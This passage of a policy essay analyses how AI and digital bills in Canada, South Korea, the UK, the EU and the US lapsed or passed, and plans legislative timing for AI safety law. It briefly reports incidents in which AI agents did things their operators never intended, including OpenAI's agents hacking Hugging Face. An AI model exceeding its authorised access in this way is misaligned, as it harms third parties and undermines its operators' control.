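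The amendments answered fair criticisms. EU legislators also added general-purpose models to their AI Act partway through, but they reached a deal within three years. The Canadian committee began its clause-by-clause review in April 2024 and was still on the privacy part at the end of the year. The Liberals lacked a majority in the House, and a dispute over government documents took up most of the House's time from late September.

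On January 6, 2025, the Governor General prorogued Parliament until March 24 at the request of Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who wanted time for his party to choose a new leader. Prorogation ends a session without an election. All pending bills die and committees dissolve, as the law firm Blakes explains in *Digital Policy Issues Face Uncertain Future After Prorogation of Parliament* (2025), and a reintroduced bill has to go through three readings in each chamber again. On March 23, Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election for April 28 (Wagner, 2025), so the House never got the chance to revive the lost bills by a vote.

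AIDA would probably have lapsed anyway. An election was due by October 2025. Before then, the committee would have had to finish the privacy part of the bill and then agree on a heavily amended AI part, and the House and the Senate would have had to pass the result.

Prorogation was a bigger setback for a cybersecurity bill, which the law firm Fasken (2025) lists among the other digital bills lost that day. The Senate had passed it in December with a correction, and the House only had to accept that change. An online harms bill also died, as an earlier version had in 2021.

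### What Canada proposed next

The government reintroduced the cybersecurity bill nearly unchanged in June 2025, but took another year to act on the other subjects. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies* that ministers published an AI strategy and introduced two bills in the last two weeks of the sitting that ended in June 2026. One bill would ban children under 16 from social media, and the other would replace the privacy law.

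The privacy bill would recognize privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for children's data, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026). It would also create rights concerning automated decisions and allow fines of up to $25 million or 5% of a company's global revenue. But the law professor Michael Geist expects the bill to take effect only around 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). A new regulator would oversee both privacy and online safety. Experts in Global News' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work* had mixed views of this plan.

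These proposals cover some uses of AI, but they don't replace the general duties AIDA would have placed on companies that build high-impact systems. If bundling had been AIDA's only problem, the government could have reintroduced it as a separate bill after the election. It had a new AI minister, Evan Solomon, and 14 months to do so before the privacy bill appeared. Bundling probably explains why AIDA didn't get a committee vote in 2024, but the government's loss of interest better explains why it wasn't reintroduced.

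### South Korea's second attempt

Members of South Korea's National Assembly first proposed a general AI law in July 2020, according to OECD (2026). In February 2023 a subcommittee merged seven proposals into one bill, but the full committee never voted on it. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's four-year term ended in May 2024.

Members of the new Assembly submitted 19 AI bills within months. The science committee combined them into one bill and approved it unanimously on November 26, according to the law firm Yulchon. On the night of December 3, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The Assembly voted to lift it within hours and impeached him on December 14. The judiciary committee, which reviews most bills before the final vote, approved the AI bill on December 17. The full Assembly passed it on December 26 by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to Bloomingbit's *'AI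 Basic Law' Passed by National Assembly*. The Assembly impeached the acting president the next day.

A divided legislature could pass a major law in such a month partly because the parties had settled the text before the crisis began and only had to vote on it. The acting president could still have vetoed the bill. He had 15 days to decide after the Assembly sent it to him on January 10, 2025, but IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation* (2025) quotes an expert who thought the size of the vote all but guaranteed the bill's success. Choi (2025), in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, gives January 21 as the date of promulgation and stresses the support from both parties.

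The April 2024 election did little to change the bill's prospects, since the same president remained in office and the same opposition party still controlled the Assembly. A lapse after such an election delays a bill but leaves its supporters in place.

The 2023 version contained the principle that companies could release new AI first and face regulation later, but the final law left it out after civil society groups objected. The AI Basic Act requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI and to manage the risks of high-impact systems, such as those used in hiring and health care. Developers of very large models have extra safety duties. The government later set the threshold for these duties at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's.

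Much of the act promotes the industry, through support for research, data infrastructure and small companies. It also gives the country's AI Safety Institute a basis in law. In the same weeks, the US Congress let bills lapse that would have done the same for the US institute. Support for industry probably made the South Korean act easier to pass, because it gave members who cared mainly about growth a reason to vote for it too.

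The penalties are also light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000), a tiny fraction of the maximum under the EU's AI Act. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, but the duties took effect on schedule on January 22, 2026. South Korea gave companies time to adapt without reopening the law, whereas the EU had to pass a second law to move its dates. Companies that ignore the rules during the grace period risk little, but those that complied on time prepared for duties that did take effect.

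Legislators amended the act on December 30, 2025, before it took effect. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly* reports that they merged nine proposals, again by agreement between the parties, and focused on AI in public services and access for vulnerable groups. As in Colorado and the EU, the approaching start date prompted amendments, but South Korea's amendments kept the main duties.

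### How the Online Safety Act survived

Theresa May's government proposed a legal duty on platforms to protect their users in a white paper, or policy paper, in April 2019. Boris Johnson's government published a draft bill in May 2021 and introduced the final version in March 2022, about six weeks before the end of the session, when the bill would have expired without carry-over.

A carry-over motion is short and usually uncontroversial. TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Carry-over)* (2026) reproduces a recent one, under which unfinished proceedings "shall be resumed in the next Session". The Commons agreed to it without a vote on the day of the bill's first main debate. The bill finished committee stage in February 2026 and resumed in the new session on May 14, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and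 Information Systems) Bill*.

The Online Safety Bill survived the change of session in spring 2022 through carry-over. It then survived two changes of prime minister because neither Liz Truss nor Rishi Sunak ended the session on taking office. UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) lists only two sessions for the bill, which became law on October 26, 2023, the last day of the second. Canada's Liberals also changed leaders while in government, but Trudeau ended the session for the leadership contest. In both countries, a change of leader ends a bill only if the session also ends.

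### The duties lost in the leadership contest

The bill would have required the largest platforms to assess the risk to adults from certain legal but harmful material, such as content promoting eating disorders, and to say how they would treat that material. A platform that allowed it would have needed ways to make users less likely to see it or to warn them about it, as Brookings' *U.K. government purges "legal but harmful" provisions* explains. The bill didn't explicitly require platforms to remove such material, but some senior Conservatives and free speech groups objected because they thought platforms would understand that the government wanted it removed.

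Ministers had planned to finish the bill's Commons stages in July 2022, but after Johnson announced his resignation, they left the remaining debate to his successor. In the leadership contest, Kemi Badenoch said the bill wasn't fit to become law, and other candidates promised to look again at its effect on free speech. Truss won and appointed a new minister, Michelle Donelan. Sunak kept Donelan in the post when he replaced Truss in October.

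Deloitte (2022) reported on November 29 that Donelan had confirmed the removal of the duties for adults. A "triple shield" replaced them, which would require platforms to remove illegal content, enforce their own terms of use consistently, and let users filter out content they didn't want to see. Donelan told the Commons on December 5 that the old provisions would have created a "quasi-legal category" (Parallel Parliament, 2022). She kept the duties to protect children and added a requirement to publish summaries of risk assessments.

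Donelan's worry was reasonable, since a platform facing large fines has little to gain from carrying a borderline post. The opposing argument is that many platforms already ban such material on paper, and a duty to assess the risks would have made them examine how their own design spreads it. Under the triple shield, a platform can also escape its duties by promising less in its terms of use. Written evidence on the UK Parliament website argued that the provisions should have stayed. It also objected that the committee reviewing the changes could examine only a handful of new clauses, which made little sense without the rest of the bill. Deloitte reported that the committee was clearly divided when it met on December 13 but seemed in the end to accept the removal.

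The contest was probably the decisive reason these duties were removed. The same party had the same majority in July and November, and the arguments against the duties were not new. But the contest let critics get commitments from candidates who needed their votes, and the pause gave the winner time to act on them. Donelan called the provisions "the anchor that was preventing this bill from getting off the ground", according to a news report on Nordot. If she was right, the bill could not have returned to the agenda unless they were removed. The Commons passed the rest of the bill in January 2023.

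### The last days before a UK election

British bills can't be carried over past an election. Once a prime minister has called one, Parliament usually sits for a few more days, known as the wash-up, before it closes. The government no longer has time to overcome resistance in the House of Lords, so it needs the opposition's agreement on which bills to pass. The opposition can ask for changes in return, or refuse, particularly if it expects to win the election.

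In 2024 the wash-up lasted two days, from Sunak's announcement of the election on the evening of May 22 to the end of the session on May 24. Parliament passed a nearly finished bill giving regulators new powers over the largest technology companies, and another on broadcasting and streaming. A bill to reform data protection law lapsed, although it had passed the Commons and completed most of its detailed review in the Lords. An AI regulation bill by Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, also lapsed, two weeks after the Lords had passed it.

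Sunak could have waited until the end of the year, and many people had expected an autumn election. In the UK and Canada, unlike in the US and the EU, the prime minister can call an election months early, so a bill's supporters can't be sure how much time they have to pass it.

### The AI bill that hasn't arrived

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for the session, repeated the aim but didn't include a bill. Ministers have not introduced one since.

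Pressure on the UK government grew in September 2026, when the AI minister told Parliament about several incidents in which AI agents had done things their operators never intended. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) lists cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The following week a government spokesperson said "we should not assume" that existing law would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

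On October 19, ministers proposed adding AI powers to the nearly finished cybersecurity bill that Parliament had carried over in the spring, rather than writing a new bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the stated purpose was to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them, with the details left to later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. She objects that ministers proposed it at the last real stage for amendments, leaving about one day to examine it. Her objection to the timing holds even if her reading is too broad, because Parliament can usually only accept or reject later regulations, not amend them.

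By late November, the cybersecurity bill was near the end of its passage through Parliament. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of advanced AI. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including that the government has no legal right to examine models before release, companies don't have to report incidents, and nobody can halt a dangerous deployment. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation, which they can withdraw.

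On December 6, business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law on frontier AI. He said the UK might lose access to the best models, and that no country could pass such a law alone. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials also feared a new regulator would end the institute's early access to American models. Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the committee, answered that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

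Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The EU has binding rules for these models and the UK doesn't, so even if those rules caused the whole difference, they affected about 4 releases in 100. This effect is modest, but the UK is a smaller market than the EU and companies could more easily do without it. The figures also concern public releases, not the institute's early access, which companies grant voluntarily and could end at any time.

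The parliamentary calendar isn't holding up this bill. The next election isn't due until 2029, Labour has a large majority, and the Commons could carry a bill over to the next session if one proved too short.

### Why some bills come back

| Bill | How it ended | Who governed next | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AIDA | Prorogation, January 2025 | Same party, new leader | No general AI bill |
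| Canada's privacy reform | Prorogation, January 2025 | Same party, new leader | New bill after 17 months |
| Canada's cybersecurity bill | Prorogation, January 2025 | Same party, new leader | Reintroduced after five months |
| South Korea's first AI bill | End of term, May 2024 | Same president, same majority in the Assembly | Merged law passed within seven months |
| UK data protection bill | Election, May 2024 | Different party | New bill after five months, law in June 2025 |
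| Holmes's AI bill in the UK | Election, May 2024 | Different party | Reintroduced in March 2025 without government support |

A change of government doesn't predict much about whether a lapsed bill will return. Labour brought back most of a Conservative data protection bill within four months of taking office, while Canada's Liberals stayed in office but abandoned their own AI bill. How far a bill had progressed is a somewhat better guide. The Canadian cybersecurity bill and the British data protection bill had both nearly finished, and their successors appeared quickly. But Holmes's bill made no further progress after passing one chamber, while the South Korean bill was revived even though it had only cleared a subcommittee.

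The three bills that returned fastest were all backed by whoever controlled the agenda, and none imposed heavy new duties on companies. The effects of these two factors are hard to separate, because ministers are more willing to spend time on a bill that few people will fight. With only six cases, it's also possible that the Korean act came back quickly mainly because AI had become more important to voters and companies since 2020, although the same change in Canada didn't help AIDA.

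The state of the text also mattered. South Korean members could start from a version that a subcommittee had already negotiated, drop the part that had drawn the most objections, and add rules on generative AI. In Canada, by contrast, Champagne's proposed amendments had overtaken AIDA's original text, but the committee never voted on them, so Solomon inherited two versions without agreement on either.

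## When to propose an AI safety law

South Korea's lapsed AI bill came back quickly partly because its supporters already had a negotiated text. Keeping a draft ready is one of four strategies for people who want an AI safety law. They can also start early in a legislative term, attach a narrow measure to a must-pass bill, or accept a smaller law and build on it later. A campaign can combine them, but the strategies rest on different assumptions about why bills fail.

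### Starting early in a term

Proposing a law early makes sense if negotiations take longer than sponsors expect and compromise gets harder as an election approaches. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) predicted early in the year that Congress would do little on AI before the midterms, because Democrats could expect better terms from the next Congress. That part of his forecast has held up. He also expected a window for legislation to open soon after January 2027 and close around late 2027, when presidential candidates begin to campaign. A candidate who wants to run on AI benefits from leaving the issue unsettled.

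The defense acts of 2020 and 2024 offer some evidence that starting early helps. The National AI Initiative Act was ready in time for the House's defense bill and became law. The AI Safety Institute bills came too late and lapsed, though the institute had also become a partisan issue by then.

More time doesn't help a majority that can't agree on a bill. Irwin, Hashim and Ford expect the new Democratic majority to fracture because many different kinds of Democrats won (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026). The party already had several competing plans in October (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell wanted government and independent experts to oversee advanced models constantly. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs wanted a new agency and an "emergency switch" to shut models down. They disliked the FRONTIER Act because it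 would preempt state laws, and party leaders resented that its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, had bypassed them.

An early proposal can also become outdated. The EU's 2021 AI proposal and Canada's 2022 proposal both lacked rules for general-purpose models. But EU legislators had enough time left to add them, so the risk of becoming outdated is a weaker objection to proposing early than disagreement within the majority.

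### Keeping a draft ready for a crisis

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments suddenly take up ideas they have ignored for years. He drew on interviews with officials, congressional staff and lobbyists who worked on health and transportation. He concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run largely independently of each other:

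- In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should fix, often after a disaster or a worrying statistic.
- In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, most of which wait for years.
- In the politics stream, elections, public opinion and pressure from interest groups change what officials are willing to do.

A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change makes officials receptive to a proposal. Advocates then have a short time to connect their proposal to the problem, and not enough time to develop a good one from scratch. Some windows are predictable, such as the scheduled renewal of a program, but a crisis can open one without warning.

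*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay on policymaking in Washington, argues that when governments adopt a policy that once seemed too extreme, it is usually because advocates skillfully used a crisis. In the EU, proposals that respond to a crisis move faster. Bressanelli and colleagues cite two packages of laws from the eurozone debt crisis, which took 405 and 545 days, compared with the average of 639.

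The AI incidents of 2026 tested this strategy in Congress. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that after OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act and asked for a committee drafting session in September. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) described a bipartisan Senate bill written largely in response to an Anthropic researcher's resignation. Congress had a visible problem and several drafts, but none had become law by early December.

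Political support was missing. President Trump answered the calls for federal legislation by denouncing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). Members of Congress were also about to leave to campaign. Senator John Kennedy, who had his own "kill switch" bill, said passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*).

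Kingdon's theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. An advocacy post, *A superintelligence bill was just introduced*, claimed that all three of its streams had come together for a bill to ban superintelligence, but Hashim and Irwin expected none of the pending AI bills to pass in 2026. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* points out that AI policy groups have produced many drafts but have hardly studied how to communicate once a crisis opens a window. Better communication might have helped in September, but it probably could not have replaced the president's support or the missing votes.

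The main danger of this strategy is that legislators will write a hasty law about the most recent accident. Rules on containing AI agents, for example, would do little about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Another post, *On using crises to shift political will for AI*, advises advocates to highlight the incidents that best support their preferred policy. This may work once or twice, but legislators could stop trusting people who seem to have the same answer to every incident. Relying on a crisis also means accepting some harm first, and with AI that harm could be severe. A finished draft reduces the risk of haste, so preparing one is worthwhile even if advocates hope to pass a law without a crisis.

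### Attaching a narrow measure to a must-pass bill

Attaching a measure to a larger bill works mainly when the measure's opponents would rather accept it than lose the whole bill. This was true of the AI research law of 2020 but not of federal preemption in 2025.

Leicht thinks a single influential legislator can easily block a contentious addition to a bill, and that each last-minute attempt uses up goodwill. He was writing about preemption, but a safety measure that surprised committee leaders in December would have the same problems.

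A measure that nobody will fight over may be too weak to matter. This is a serious objection to attaching mandatory testing or liability to a defense bill, but a less serious one to attaching measures that build the government's capacity. For example, a permanent legal basis for a testing institute wouldn't restrict any company, but later laws would need the institute's staff and methods.

To avoid weak measures, Leicht also recommends building safety requirements into bills on subjects that voters already care about. For example, a child safety law could require developers to test models for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Those tests are also relevant to more dangerous systems. He argues that negotiators could easily drop a separate section on advanced AI but would find it harder to remove tests that are central to the child safety provisions.

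### Accepting a smaller law first

Supporters of starting with a modest law think it makes a stronger one easier to pass. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends this approach in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form AI's dangers would take or how to test for them. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, because the reports they required could later help legislators write targeted rules. By mid-2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify mandatory outside testing and giving the government power to block a release.

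Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, made a similar case on OpenAI's behalf in September. He asked Congress to accept an imperfect law before it adjourned. Until then, he wanted states to adopt similar laws that Congress could later turn into a national standard. He also listed California's SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, although the company had opposed it in 2025. This suggests that a company's resistance can fade once a modest law is in place. But both men work for companies that these laws would regulate and that could benefit from a light national standard.

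The failed privacy bill of 2022 shows the risk of refusing a compromise. That November, a contributor to Brookings' *Around the halls* (2022) urged Congress to pass the bill in the lame-duck session, warning that a future Congress was "unlikely to do better" and could do far worse. Congress let the bill lapse, and the next attempt also failed.

AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* raises the most important objection, that a weak federal law can work like a moratorium by stopping states from passing stronger ones. Suppose, for example, that a strong law is worth 100 and has a 40% chance of passing in the next few years if Congress does nothing now, so waiting is worth 40. Suppose also that a small law is worth 30, but passing it cuts the strong law's chance to 25% because some members consider the problem solved. Passing the small law is still better, because it is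 worth 30 plus a 25% chance of gaining the other 70, or 47.5. But if the small law also cancels state laws worth 20, its own value falls to 10 and the total is 10 plus 25% of 90, or 32.5, which makes waiting better.

Advocates should look at a small law's preemption clause first. Anthropic's proposal would let Congress override state law only if the federal system were at least as strict, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, published in November, includes a federal minimum.

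### An EU law before the 2029 election

The next European Parliament election is due in June 2029. The table counts back from April 26 of that year at the pace of earlier laws. This assumes that Parliament's last sitting before the election will end that day, as the last one before the 2024 election ended on April 25, and that a law has to be complete by then.

| Pace | Days | Latest date for the proposal |
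|---|---|---|
| The AI Act, from proposal to signature | About 1,150 | March 3, 2026 |
| Average EU law | 639 | July 27, 2027 |
| Slower eurozone crisis package | 545 | October 29, 2027 |
| Faster eurozone crisis package | 405 | March 17, 2028 |
| The 2026 amendments to the AI Act | 250 | August 19, 2028 |

A law proposed now would not pass before the election if it took as long as the AI Act. This is true even if we count only to Parliament's final vote on the Act, which came 1,057 days after it was proposed, because the deadline for proposing a new law would have been in early June 2026.

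A law proposed at the end of July 2027 would have a tight schedule. If trilogues again have to end in early February, this time in 2029, and take six months, as they did for the AI Act, Parliament and the Council would both need positions by August 2028. National governments would have about a year to agree on theirs, compared with more than 19 months for the AI Act.

Four countries would chair the Council in that time. Greece would start the work in the second half of 2027, and Italy would need to finish the Council's position in the first half of 2028. Latvia would then lead most of the trilogues. Luxembourg, which takes over in January 2029, would have about five weeks to close a deal and would then manage the final votes. Italy, Latvia and Luxembourg form a trio, so advocates have until late 2027 to get the file onto their shared agenda.

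Germany's next regular federal election is due between late January and late March 2029, just as the trilogues would be ending. Research suggests that a pending election in a large country makes an EU deal less likely. A safer plan is to finish the trilogues in December 2028, under Latvia's Council presidency, as Spain's presidency did with the AI Act in December 2023. For that, Parliament and the Council would both need to adopt their negotiating positions by June 2028.

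An AI safety law would probably take longer than the average, since complex files that give the EU new powers tend to move more slowly. The Commission usually holds a twelve-week public consultation and writes an impact assessment before it proposes a major law. Advocates who want a proposal by July 2027 therefore need the Commission to be working on it by early that year. If the file still runs late, they should at least seek a vote by the full Parliament before the election, because such a vote protects a file better than committee work does.

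### A US law from January 2027

Sponsors can reintroduce this year's unfinished AI bills on January 3, 2027, but the bills have to go through committee again. The table is based on the assumption that Congress will handle the defense act on roughly the same schedule as in 2026.

| Date | Event | What an AI bill's supporters need |
|---|---|---|
| January 3, 2027 | Democrats take control of both chambers | An agreed text, or a short list of options |
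| January to April 2027 | Hearings | Support from committee chairs and some Republicans |
| May and June 2027 | House committee drafts the defense act | Any narrow measure ready to attach |
| July to October 2027 | Main period for floor votes, apart from the August recess | 60 votes in the Senate |
| Late 2027 | Presidential campaigns begin | The most disputed points settled |
| May and June 2028 | Drafting of the next defense act | A second chance for narrow measures |
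| November 7, 2028 | Election | A public vote already on record |
| Mid-November to December 2028 | Lame-duck session | Leaders' agreement on a package |
| January 3, 2029 | The Congress ends | A signed law, or a new start |

Hearings are likely to come first. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar promised Democrats would call AI companies' chief executives before Congress. Hearings can win public support for a bill, but they take weeks from a window that may last less than a year. The Take It Down Act became law 136 days into its Congress, with almost no opposition and a text the Senate had already passed. A bill with mandatory testing would probably take longer, and even at the same pace the president would not sign it until mid-May.

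The defense act usually passes in December, but the deadline for adding to it comes earlier. *FY27 NDAA Advances* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee was already adopting amendments to the current one in early June 2026. Sponsors of a narrow AI measure should have the text ready in April or May. They should also consult the senior Republicans on the relevant committees, who may be able to block the measure even from the minority.

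The president's signature is the hardest step to plan for. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto will favor a light-touch law. Leicht thought President Trump would probably sign an AI law that had broad support in Congress, because a veto would hurt Vice President JD Vance's chances in the 2028 election.

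Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a survey in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. But in another survey before the midterms, reported by Hashim and colleagues, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote. A president could therefore probably veto a popular AI safety law without losing many votes. Support from AI companies may not be enough either. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's latest proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

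Supporters can give the president more reason not to veto a measure by putting it in the defense act. When Trump vetoed that act in December 2020, Congress overrode him, and the AI research law inside it took effect. A separate AI bill would need far more Republican votes to override a veto than to pass. Sponsors should therefore plan two versions for 2027. The president might sign a broad bill in exchange for some preemption of state laws, and if he refuses, sponsors could put a narrow measure in the defense act.

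Relying mainly on the lame-duck session of 2028 is a poor plan. If a Democrat wins the presidency and Democrats keep Congress, they can wait a few weeks for a more sympathetic president, so they would have less reason to compromise in December than if they had lost. A bill that reaches the president after about December 21 could also die by pocket veto when the Congress ends.

### Protecting a law after it passes

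A long gap before a law takes effect gives legislators time to reopen it, as the postponements in Colorado and the EU showed. If a federal law is signed in the fall of 2027, its main duties should begin before January 2029, when a new Congress and a new president could delay them.

Some duties can't start until an agency has written rules. Under Anthropic's proposal, companies would have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect, according to The Decoder. This avoids the EU's problem of duties that apply before standards are ready, but an administration that opposes the law could delay the rules. The statute could limit this risk by setting a final date for the duties to start, as the Commission's original plan for postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties did. The agency should also finish its rules by the spring of 2028, because the next Congress can usually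 cancel rules finished later that year. If the law is signed in late 2027, the agency would have only a few months to do this, so the most important duties should be in the statute and not depend on rules.

Review clauses give both legislators and a law's opponents a planned occasion to seek changes. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to report on the whole law by August 2, 2029. That is two months after the European election, so a new Parliament will have most of its five-year term to respond. A review due in the last months of a term would be less useful, because legislators would either rush the changes or leave them to their successors.

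An expiry date favors whoever is content to see the measure end, as the lapse of the EU's temporary law on scanning messages showed. Safety advocates should therefore resist expiry dates on companies' duties and seek them on preemption. The month of enactment also matters. A three-year preemption clause like the one in the Obernolte–Trahan draft would expire in October 2030 if Congress enacted it in October 2027, and companies would have to seek a renewal during a midterm campaign. If Congress enacted it in December 2027, it would expire during the 2030 lame-duck session, when Congress might renew it in a year-end package.

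Legislators must also decide who can change technical thresholds. A threshold based on training computation can become too high if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold for models with systemic risk by a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the Legislature has to enact them. The EU's method is faster, but an administration opposed to the law could use such a power to exempt the models the law was meant to cover. A law could address this by letting an agency extend the law's coverage but requiring a legislative vote to reduce it.

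### Whether AI moves too fast for legislation

An EU law takes 21 months on average. Congress can take years to act, and Amodei thinks AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in that time. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people in AI safety have given up on legislation because they fear that AI systems will soon be able to train more powerful successors by themselves, perhaps by the summer of 2027. If they are right, the EU calendar doesn't matter, and most of the dates on the US calendar come too late.

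A law written quickly can regulate the wrong thing. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it has become difficult to control. He thinks a strict law in 2023 or 2024 could have created pointless paperwork and missed the most serious risks. Colorado's experience supports this warning, since legislators passed its AI law four weeks after it was introduced and replaced it before its duties began. A slow process doesn't guarantee a lasting law either. The EU spent three years on the AI Act and also had to reopen it.

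The duties that legislators postponed in both places required companies to assess and control risks using methods that were still unsettled. Duties to report incidents, protect whistleblowers or let inspectors examine a model depend much less on such methods, so legislators can reasonably pass them quickly and leave detailed safety standards to an agency. An emergency power to stop a model is also quick to write, but it is easier to abuse. Amodei would limit the government's power to block models to four kinds of risk, with safeguards against political favoritism.

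States may be able to act soonest. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor proposed giving the state authority to limit AI systems' self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, according to Hashim and colleagues. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the Legislature on the report's recommendations starting in January. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, but legislators can make a bill effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in each house. SB 53's final Senate vote in 2025 would have met that requirement, but SB 1047's Assembly vote in 2024 would have fallen six votes short.
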